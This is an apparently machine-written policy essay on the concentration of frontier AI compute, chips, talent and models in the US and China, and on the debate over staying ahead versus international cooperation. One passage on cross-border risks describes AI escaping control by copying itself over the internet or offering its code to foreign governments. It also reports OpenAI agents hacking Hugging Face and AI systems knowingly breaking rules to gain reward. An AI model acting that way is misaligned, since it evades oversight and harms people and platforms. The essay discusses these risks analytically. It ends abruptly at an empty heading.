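# Concentration of Frontier AI in a Few Countries and the Case for International Cooperation over Unilateral Restriction

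## The question and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the world's leading AI models, and the two countries hold most of the computing power that such models need. If AI far more capable than people ever arrives, most observers expect it to arrive in one of them first. They disagree about what ought to follow. Some want their own country to stay ahead. Others want it to limit its own AI before anybody else does. A third group wants states to agree on rules that bind all the leaders at once, and a fourth cares most about whether the rest of the world gets a share of the technology and the income from it. (One person can hold two of these positions, and several of the people below do.)

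Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that was at the frontier two years ago usually isn't now.

### How a frontier model is made, and where

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the data through a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. In post-training, the developers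 refine the model with further examples and by rewarding good answers. Finally, they connect it to tools and a user interface, and release it or keep it for themselves.

Running a finished model takes chips too, and newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more. This processing power is called compute, and people usually measure it in advanced chips or operations per second. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

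National location matters because the chips used for frontier AI fill data centres, and the government of the territory where a data centre stands can inspect it, license it or cut off its power. Other governments can't do that, although they may be able to keep the chips from getting there. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain it a good deal of leverage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a large share of the advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

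The other ingredients are harder to contain. Researchers can emigrate with their know-how. Carlsmith thinks research on algorithms is harder to monitor than chips, and as algorithms improve, any compute that escapes a restriction can do more. Some developers release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with the hardware can run and nobody can recall. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it helps those behind to catch up. It therefore shortens a country's lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of another country's.

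### Superintelligence, and whether it is close

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A few researchers think AGI already exists, but superintelligence is still hypothetical.

US official usage has made the meaning of "superintelligence" less clear. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from an existing statute. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes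 predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which would include a film recommender. So "leadership in SI" in a US document may mean leadership in AI of any kind. The dispute over who reaches superintelligence first concerns the older sense of the term, written as one word.

People who expect it soon have two main reasons. The first is that capability rises predictably with compute, for which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, cites more than a decade of evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if this continues for only another year or two. The second reason is that AI used in AI research may produce better AI, which helps more, leading to what some writers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible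 in the amount of engineering that AI coding agents do. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. That survey is three years old, which is a long time in this field, and many people now expect AI to reach that level within a decade.

One doubt is that progress may slow. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau before 2030 plausible, for instance because data or energy runs short, though they consider a dramatic acceleration plausible too. The other doubt is that progress may continue but change the world less quickly than enthusiasts think, because even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production. This second doubt is more about what the owner of a superintelligence could do with it than about when it arrives, and Rendall and colleagues attribute it to James Fearon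 and Paul Scharre, among others.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence would have one. Fearon doubts this, arguing that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to eliminate any advantage before it has much effect.

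### Two kinds of unilateral restriction

A unilateral restriction is a limit that one country imposes without agreement from others. The term covers two policies that have opposite effects, and people in the debate often fail to distinguish them.

A domestic limit restrains AI development on a country's own territory. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for one in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026 (date from Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). He wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. No such law exists yet. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. American voters have already passed more modest domestic limits, approving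 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November's midterm elections.

An export restriction denies foreigners chips, models or know-how without restricting domestic developers. The standard example is the US controls on sales of highly capable AI chips to China. The US has loosened these controls more than once. Rendall and colleagues mention the decision to let the American chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

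A domestic limit reduces the lead of the country that adopts it, whereas an export restriction is meant to lengthen that lead. They also fail in different ways. When a rule stops an activity, leakage is the share of it that reappears abroad or in secret. Under a domestic limit, a laboratory might relocate, or investors might move their money to a foreign competitor. Under an export restriction, people might smuggle chips. Evidence that one kind leaks is therefore weak evidence about the other, and the claim that "unilateral restriction doesn't work" is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind. Supporting one also doesn't imply opposing the other. Amodei lists chip export controls among the policies that Anthropic has pushed for, and by September was also calling on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

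### The argument for cooperation

Reduced to its steps, the case for acting together goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI capability is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China.
2. One state may therefore reach superintelligence before the others.
3. If a country limits AI on its own territory, the work moves abroad or into secret instead of stopping.
4. So safety needs rules that bind all the leading states.
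5. Countries outside the lead will join such an arrangement only if they gain from it.

The first and third premises are in slight tension, because the more concentrated the capability is, the fewer places displaced work can go. If only two countries can do the work and one restricts it, the third premise is in effect a claim about the other.

Premise 4 also depends less on premise 3 than the "so" implies. Even if an American limit caused no leakage, Chinese developers would continue their existing work, which isn't leakage in the strict sense. That alone could make common rules necessary, provided that AI built in one country can hurt people in another.

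AI developed in one country could harm people in others through loss of control or misuse. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system could spread copies of itself over the internet, as Rendall and colleagues describe, or send its own code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. A country that had never built such a system would be as exposed as the one that had. Someone with access to a model could also use it to help with a cyberattack or create a pathogen, and the victims could be anywhere. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and where both dangers depend on how carefully each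 developer trains, tests and safeguards its models. In the worst case, the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. The likelihood of these dangers is disputed. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible result. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems weren't capable of causing loss of control. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward.

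The rules in premise 4 could be shared safety standards or a common pace. Shared safety standards are tests, thresholds and duties for frontier AI that several countries apply alike. For example, they might require a developer to take certain precautions once its model has a certain capability. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks along these lines in 2025, mostly as voluntary commitments. A common pace is an agreed and verified slowdown or cap that binds all leading developers at once. Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others comply. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a developer may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by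 about two months. The waiting period would be a domestic limit if Congress alone imposed it, but a common pace if Beijing imposed it too and each side could check on the other.

### Where the four views part

People who want their country to stay ahead accept the first three premises, and they see the third as a good reason to have no limits, since limits would shift work to a rival. They reject the fourth, at least as a starting point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead to work on safety and then oversee an international regime from a position of strength, so common rules would come after the race. The fifth premise is barely relevant to this view unless the leading country wants allies.

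People who think a country should restrain itself first either deny premise 3 or think it is exaggerated, and they may also hope that others will follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version for companies, which would stop training and start again if nobody else stopped. Lifland applies similar reasoning to the United States, which he thinks should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. But he also accepts premise 4, since he thinks safety needs many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. In this literature, "restraint" can also mean something that doesn't require a country to slow its AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word for a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful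 AI to threaten other states, so that they have less reason to attack first.

Supporters of international cooperation accept premises 1 to 4. Many put less weight on the fifth, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI even if no other country joined. Rendall and colleagues survey proposals ranging from a worldwide moratorium to an international agency or a single international project. The five premises don't establish that such rules would work, so a critic can accept all five and still expect the other side to cheat. Carlsmith favours building the capacity to slow down, but he thinks the hard questions are about what is feasible and desirable in practice. He worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give up ground to authoritarian regimes.

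The fourth view rests mainly on premises 1 and 5. Benefit sharing means giving countries that do not lead in AI access to AI, to compute or to the income from them. Some of these countries are middle powers, which have wealth or technical strength but no frontier developer that rivals those of the US or China. Many others have neither wealth nor technical strength. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, asks for fair access to compute and data in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, and ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion. This view does not need premises 2 and 3, since the inequality it concerns already exists. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

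## How concentrated compute, chips, talent and leading models are

Most statements about the concentration of AI compute rely on one estimate. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used to develop AI, estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in ordinary supercomputing, had marginal shares. GPUs are the chips most developers use to train and run AI. A cluster is a large group of connected GPUs, and its performance is how many operations per second it could perform with every chip at full speed.

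Other publications repeat Epoch's estimate, sometimes in a form that makes it look new. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts 90% of frontier computing power in the US and China, which is the sum of Epoch's 75% for the US and 15% for China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also uses Epoch's US figure, and adds that the European Union has less than 5%. The three sources therefore count as one piece of evidence, which is a year and a half old.

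Epoch's data also undercount Chinese systems, which are harder to identify. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used the data but treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

### Following the chips instead

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips ended up, so its count doesn't depend on finding data centres. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, compared with five to one in the older count. This doesn't necessarily mean China's share has fallen, because the older count covers known clusters in a single month, while the new one covers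 several years of deliveries.

Smuggling complicates any count of chips that relies on customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways, one using allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other using evidence about the vendors and brokers who resell them in China. Every successfully smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and Epoch AI finds that they overlap substantially.

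One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, which would give China about 13%. The low and high ends of the smuggling range would put its share at roughly 11% and 20%. These are rough calculations based entirely on Epoch's numbers, but China is a distant second even at the top of the range.

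Other estimates of the American advantage in compute include five to one in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, about seven to one from Dan Wang in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), and nine to one from Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Because estimates vary so much, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly so that the US government could learn how much compute China has.

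All these numbers quickly become outdated. The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had in January.

### One Chinese data centre, seen from above

National compute totals rest on many assumptions, so it helps to look at a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the compute at a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

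AI chips give off a lot of heat, and satellites can photograph the rooftop equipment that removes it. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of the cooling units and worked out how much heat they could remove. From that, they worked out how much power the servers inside could draw. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had so few cooling towers. The four remaining buildings came to 286 megawatts. They judged three of these to be running, partly because the images showed coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans, which appear when a fan is moving. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month lag between sale and installation, to work out which chips would be in the racks.

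Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which is projected to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

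TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in the same region. Each chip has about half the speed of an H100, so the order would provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference (answering users' requests) and has no current plans to train models on them.

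Colossus 2 now has over a million H100-equivalents. By Epoch's total, China owns enough chips for a training run on that scale, but it would need about half of them for that one run, and they are spread across many sites. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, holds that China doesn't need parity because it has enough GPUs to match the scale of a leading American training run even with a much smaller total, but it took that scale to be about 100,000 GPUs.

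### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer in a third, so how concentrated compute appears depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that the companies that own compute are not always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, and the owners also run their chips for cloud customers, search features and advertising. Much American compute is therefore not used to advance frontier AI.

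Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they likely rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, if press reports are accurate, and cites a simulation by ChinaTalk's analysts that produced a figure of around 1 million. The higher figure would raise the compute available to China by at least 80%. Much of the rented compute is, or will be, in Malaysia. Counts by location assign it to Malaysia and counts by ownership assign it to the cloud operator, so neither shows how much compute Chinese developers can use. But a government can cut off rented compute far more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip.

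### The chip supply chain

The two countries that hold most of the finished AI chips can't make them alone. An AI chip has a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it that feed it data. Making an AI chip takes at least five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who leads | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon) | Huawei, whose best chip has about half the speed of a 2022 Nvidia H100 |
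| Lithography | Machines print the circuit pattern on silicon with light | Netherlands (ASML) | Probably no advanced machines of its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | A foundry makes the logic dies | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Memory | A manufacturer stacks memory dies on top of one another | South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) | CXMT, about two generations behind |
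| Packaging | A manufacturer joins logic and memory in one unit | Taiwan (TSMC) | Domestic partners, on whose yields Huawei's plans depend |

The assessments of China come mostly from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch also mentions a teardown of the Ascend 910C, which was Huawei's best chip in 2025 and is the one used at Horinger. The chip's logic dies came from TSMC and its memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both, partly through smuggling. In Epoch's model, Huawei uses up the last of these stocks in 2026.

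Memory is the tightest constraint at the moment. Huawei reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the chips that need it most and uses a slower kind in the others. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If anything, these figures overstate Huawei's usable computing power, because its less mature software gets less out of the hardware. Huawei does better on system size, joining 384 chips into one high-speed unit, while a comparable Nvidia system has 72.

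American companies also depend on foreign suppliers. CNAS concludes that no country, including the US, can fully control the inputs to frontier AI, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. For a group of states that wanted to restrain frontier AI, this dependence is arguably more important than the number of finished chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have essentially no leading models, but a sustained refusal by any one of them to supply the chip industry would slow the production of advanced chips everywhere.

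### Talent

Talent is harder to measure than chips. The best-known attempt, by the think tank MacroPolo, looked at authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Close to half of the top tier had taken their first degree in China and fewer than a fifth in the United States, yet more of them worked in the United States than in China. The data are four years old, which is a long time in this field, and conference papers are a poor guide to companies that keep their best work secret. But the finding that many top researchers train in China and work in the United States is consistent with more recent accounts.

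IFP, an American think tank, notes that China produces more PhD graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States does. Many Chinese researchers nevertheless move to American labs because, according to Wang, the salaries are higher, the colleagues are good, and there is much more compute. At least two of these advantages depend on money, and Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

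Talent partly follows compute, so it isn't really a separate form of concentration. It's also the easiest input to lose, because researchers, unlike data centres, can leave. American strength here relies heavily on foreigners who need permission to stay, so a stricter visa policy could weaken the US without any action by China. Even a few departures would matter if those researchers had worked on the newest models.

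### Leading models, and how far behind China is

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. He adds up the estimated training compute for each year in Epoch's database of notable models and assigns it to countries, splitting a multinational model's compute equally among them. The totals omit models with no compute estimate, so they are not a complete count. CNAS gets a similar result from a public leaderboard, where companies from the two countries made virtually all the top-ranked models.

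Other countries also train models, but on a smaller scale. South Korea's SK Telecom pre-trained a 519-billion-parameter model in about 73 days on at most 1,536 H100-generation Nvidia chips. Horinger has around fifty times as much compute as those chips provide.

Most recent estimates put China three to nine months behind the United States. AI Futures Project estimates three to six months, and Wang estimates six to nine. Some observers think the gap is growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the gap as widening to nine months, from between three and six, as Washington and the American labs cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, rate China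 more highly, placing its models at the frontier and calling ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world.

The usual way to estimate the lag in months is to measure how long a Chinese model took to match a test score that an American model reached first. This method is simple and measures what users can get, but it depends on the test and covers only released models. Models that American labs keep to themselves make the lag look shorter than it is. Parrack mentions, for example, that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns.

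Another way to measure the gap in compute is to convert it into time. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country with one seventh of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 2.1 years earlier (log 7 divided by log 2.5). The lag is 1.8 years if the ratio is five to one and 2.4 years if it is nine to one. The chips themselves have a longer lag. Epoch thinks Huawei's are about four years behind Nvidia's.

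China is years behind in chips, about two years behind in total compute and less than a year behind in models. These gaps can differ for a few reasons.

The United States and China each divide their chips among many companies and uses, so the American lead of nine to one is smaller between individual labs. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, he thinks this amounts to perhaps 1.9 times the research speed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a chip shortage harms a single training run less than a whole ecosystem. A country can put its best chips into one impressive model and have too few for everything else.

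But a compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 still converts to a lag of about 1.4 years, longer than the nine-month lag in models. Smuggled and rented chips, which the ratios leave out, may explain some of the difference. Copying and clever engineering presumably explain the rest, because following takes fewer resources than leading. If so, the short lag in models is weak evidence of how fast China would move with nobody to follow, and the gap in compute is the better guide.

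### What could spread capability, or concentrate it further

Open-weight models already make capable AI widely available. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking Chinese releases. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same infrastructure that secures America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. For most governments with a model project, open weights are the only practical route to a capable system, and CNAS finds that Meta's Llama is the most common starting point. Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to advance it, because a country that adapts a published model can run it indefinitely but still depends on others to train the next one.

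Distillation helps the runner-up more. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, wants US policymakers to disrupt Chinese labs' efforts to distil American models. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival could take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. He adds that frontier labs aren't on course to secure themselves against a state. All of these methods reduce the lead in models but not the lead in compute.

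More efficient algorithms have a less certain effect. IFP notes that DeepSeek matched the efficiency of its American competitors in 2025, and a method that halves the compute needed for training helps whoever is short of chips most. But the leaders can also adopt the method if it is published or they find it themselves, and they have more chips to run it on. Efficiency gains let more countries reach last year's frontier, but may not change the gap between the top two.

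Planned data centres in the Gulf and Asia would change where AI compute is located. Epoch's 2025 list of planned sites includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt project in South Korea and a 1-gigawatt site in the Indian state of Gujarat. Epoch very roughly estimates that the full Abu Dhabi campus could hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the world had at the start of this year. But projects on this scale are often delayed, and the Iranian military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region. The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus with several American companies as operating partners. The Emirates would gain the power to inspect the campus or switch it off, but American companies might still train the models there.

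Capital, by contrast, favors America. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares a similar figure with the $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions also make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese firms. Given these disadvantages and Huawei's low output, China's share of the world's compute looks likely to fall unless it can import, smuggle or rent much more. A fall isn't certain, because *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China anyway.

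Electricity is the input where the United States is weakest. China has several times as much generating capacity, and American projects increasingly wait for grid connections and permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, excluding China, and found that speed mattered more than power prices or tax breaks. A large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Another year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The restrictions on data centres that American voters approved in November could cause such delays.

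However, China can't easily turn its surplus electricity into AI. Everlyn and colleagues count 24 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. That is a ratio of only 2.3 to 1, while the ratio for AI compute is between 5 and 9 to 1. China has the electricity and the buildings, but not enough good chips to put in them.

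## The case for one country staying ahead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who calls himself one of the "point people" on American AI policy, has defended the American lead all year. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, ranking this above worries about safety or jobs, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 20 November he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

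*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) distinguishes staying ahead of China in technology generally, which most American politicians want, from racing to build superintelligence first. A country can pursue a general advantage without joining the race, and most of the serious objections apply only to the race.

### A lead in AI generally

The Trump administration set out the broader aim in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's main reason for racing is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That could be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. The plan therefore calls for less regulation, more data centres and power stations, efforts to get allies to adopt American chips and models, and tighter export controls to keep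 adversaries from benefiting. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), which reprints much of the plan with comments from the think tank's staff, Vivek Chilukuri argues that allies who already worry about depending on American cloud companies may not want to build on the technology of a country that talks of dominance.

A model that finds security flaws can help attackers, but it can also help software owners fix the flaws first, which is the basis of Bessent's claim about defence. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in April Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model, which could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. The Treasury has worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch such vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful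 Models*. A lead of some months gives defenders that long to make repairs before a rival has a similar model. This is a real benefit, but an American hospital that doesn't patch its software gains nothing from it.

Bessent also believes that China discusses AI risks with the United States only because it is behind. This is plausible, since the side that is behind has the most to gain from limits on both. But by the same logic, the leader has less reason to accept any limits. After his September meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

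### A race to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the more ambitious argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that China could reach superintelligence too once its leaders understood what was at stake. He thought China would build more power stations and data centres than the United States and steal the algorithms.

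Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain the military stakes. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons about 20 to 30 years more advanced, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

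Aschenbrenner concludes from this that a democracy must be first. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings because they needed soldiers and police who could turn on them. A dictator with robotic forces that obeyed only him wouldn't have to worry about this, and his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner says he isn't sure what the right values are, and that he favours democracy because it can correct its mistakes, not because its values are better.

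The last step concerns safety. He thinks a treaty to restrain superintelligence is "fanciful" as long as a few months' lead could decide the outcome, because either side could break out of the treaty and win. He hopes instead for a lead long enough to allow a pause at the critical moment, and says that having two years rather than two months could be decisive.

Parts of Aschenbrenner's argument now look wrong. China has the electricity for the largest training clusters but lacks the chips, whereas he expected electricity to limit such clusters and thought China could probably make enough chips. The American lead in models is less than a year, which is closer to the lead he considered hopeless than to the one he considered healthy.

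### AI that does AI research

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI took over AI research. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, but once a model can do their work, a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. With its present advantage in compute, the United States could run several times as many artificial researchers as China, and their discoveries would improve the next generation of artificial researchers. China's large supply of graduates would then matter less. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme of three scenarios Anthropic published in June, AI systems build their own successors and only compute limits the pace.

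In the same essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude's share was over 90% in September and daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

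More code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. Anthropic conceded that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain, according to Tokenfeed. In March it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports. The company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. By August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

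Researchers also have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. Anthropic tested the first of these by asking whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Scientific American reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told his followers that the big companies were joining a "hype train". That's a fair worry, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but a company that only wanted to impress investors would probably not have volunteered that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

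Suppose research did become four times faster. Say two countries progress at the same speed, with the leader six months ahead, and the leader then automates its research. The follower reaches the same point six months later and speeds up as well. By then the leader has made

4 × 0.5 years = 2 years

of progress at the old rate, and it stays that far ahead while both continue at the new speed. On the calendar the lead is still six months, but it now holds two years' worth of technology. If research only doubled in speed, the same lead would hold one year's worth.

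The result depends heavily on what the follower does. If the follower never automates its research, then after one year the leader is ahead by 3.5 years of progress at the old rate (the original half year plus the three extra years it gained). If the follower instead steals the automated researcher on the day the leader finishes it, and has enough chips to run it, both countries speed up together. The lead then shrinks from six months to about six weeks, because the same gap takes less time to cross.

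Faster research helps with military superiority more than with safety. In the example where both countries automate six months apart, the leader can still stop for at most six months before the follower catches up. AI might help safety researchers get more done in those months, but it doesn't add time for things that need calendar time, such as watching how a system behaves in use or passing a law.

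### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

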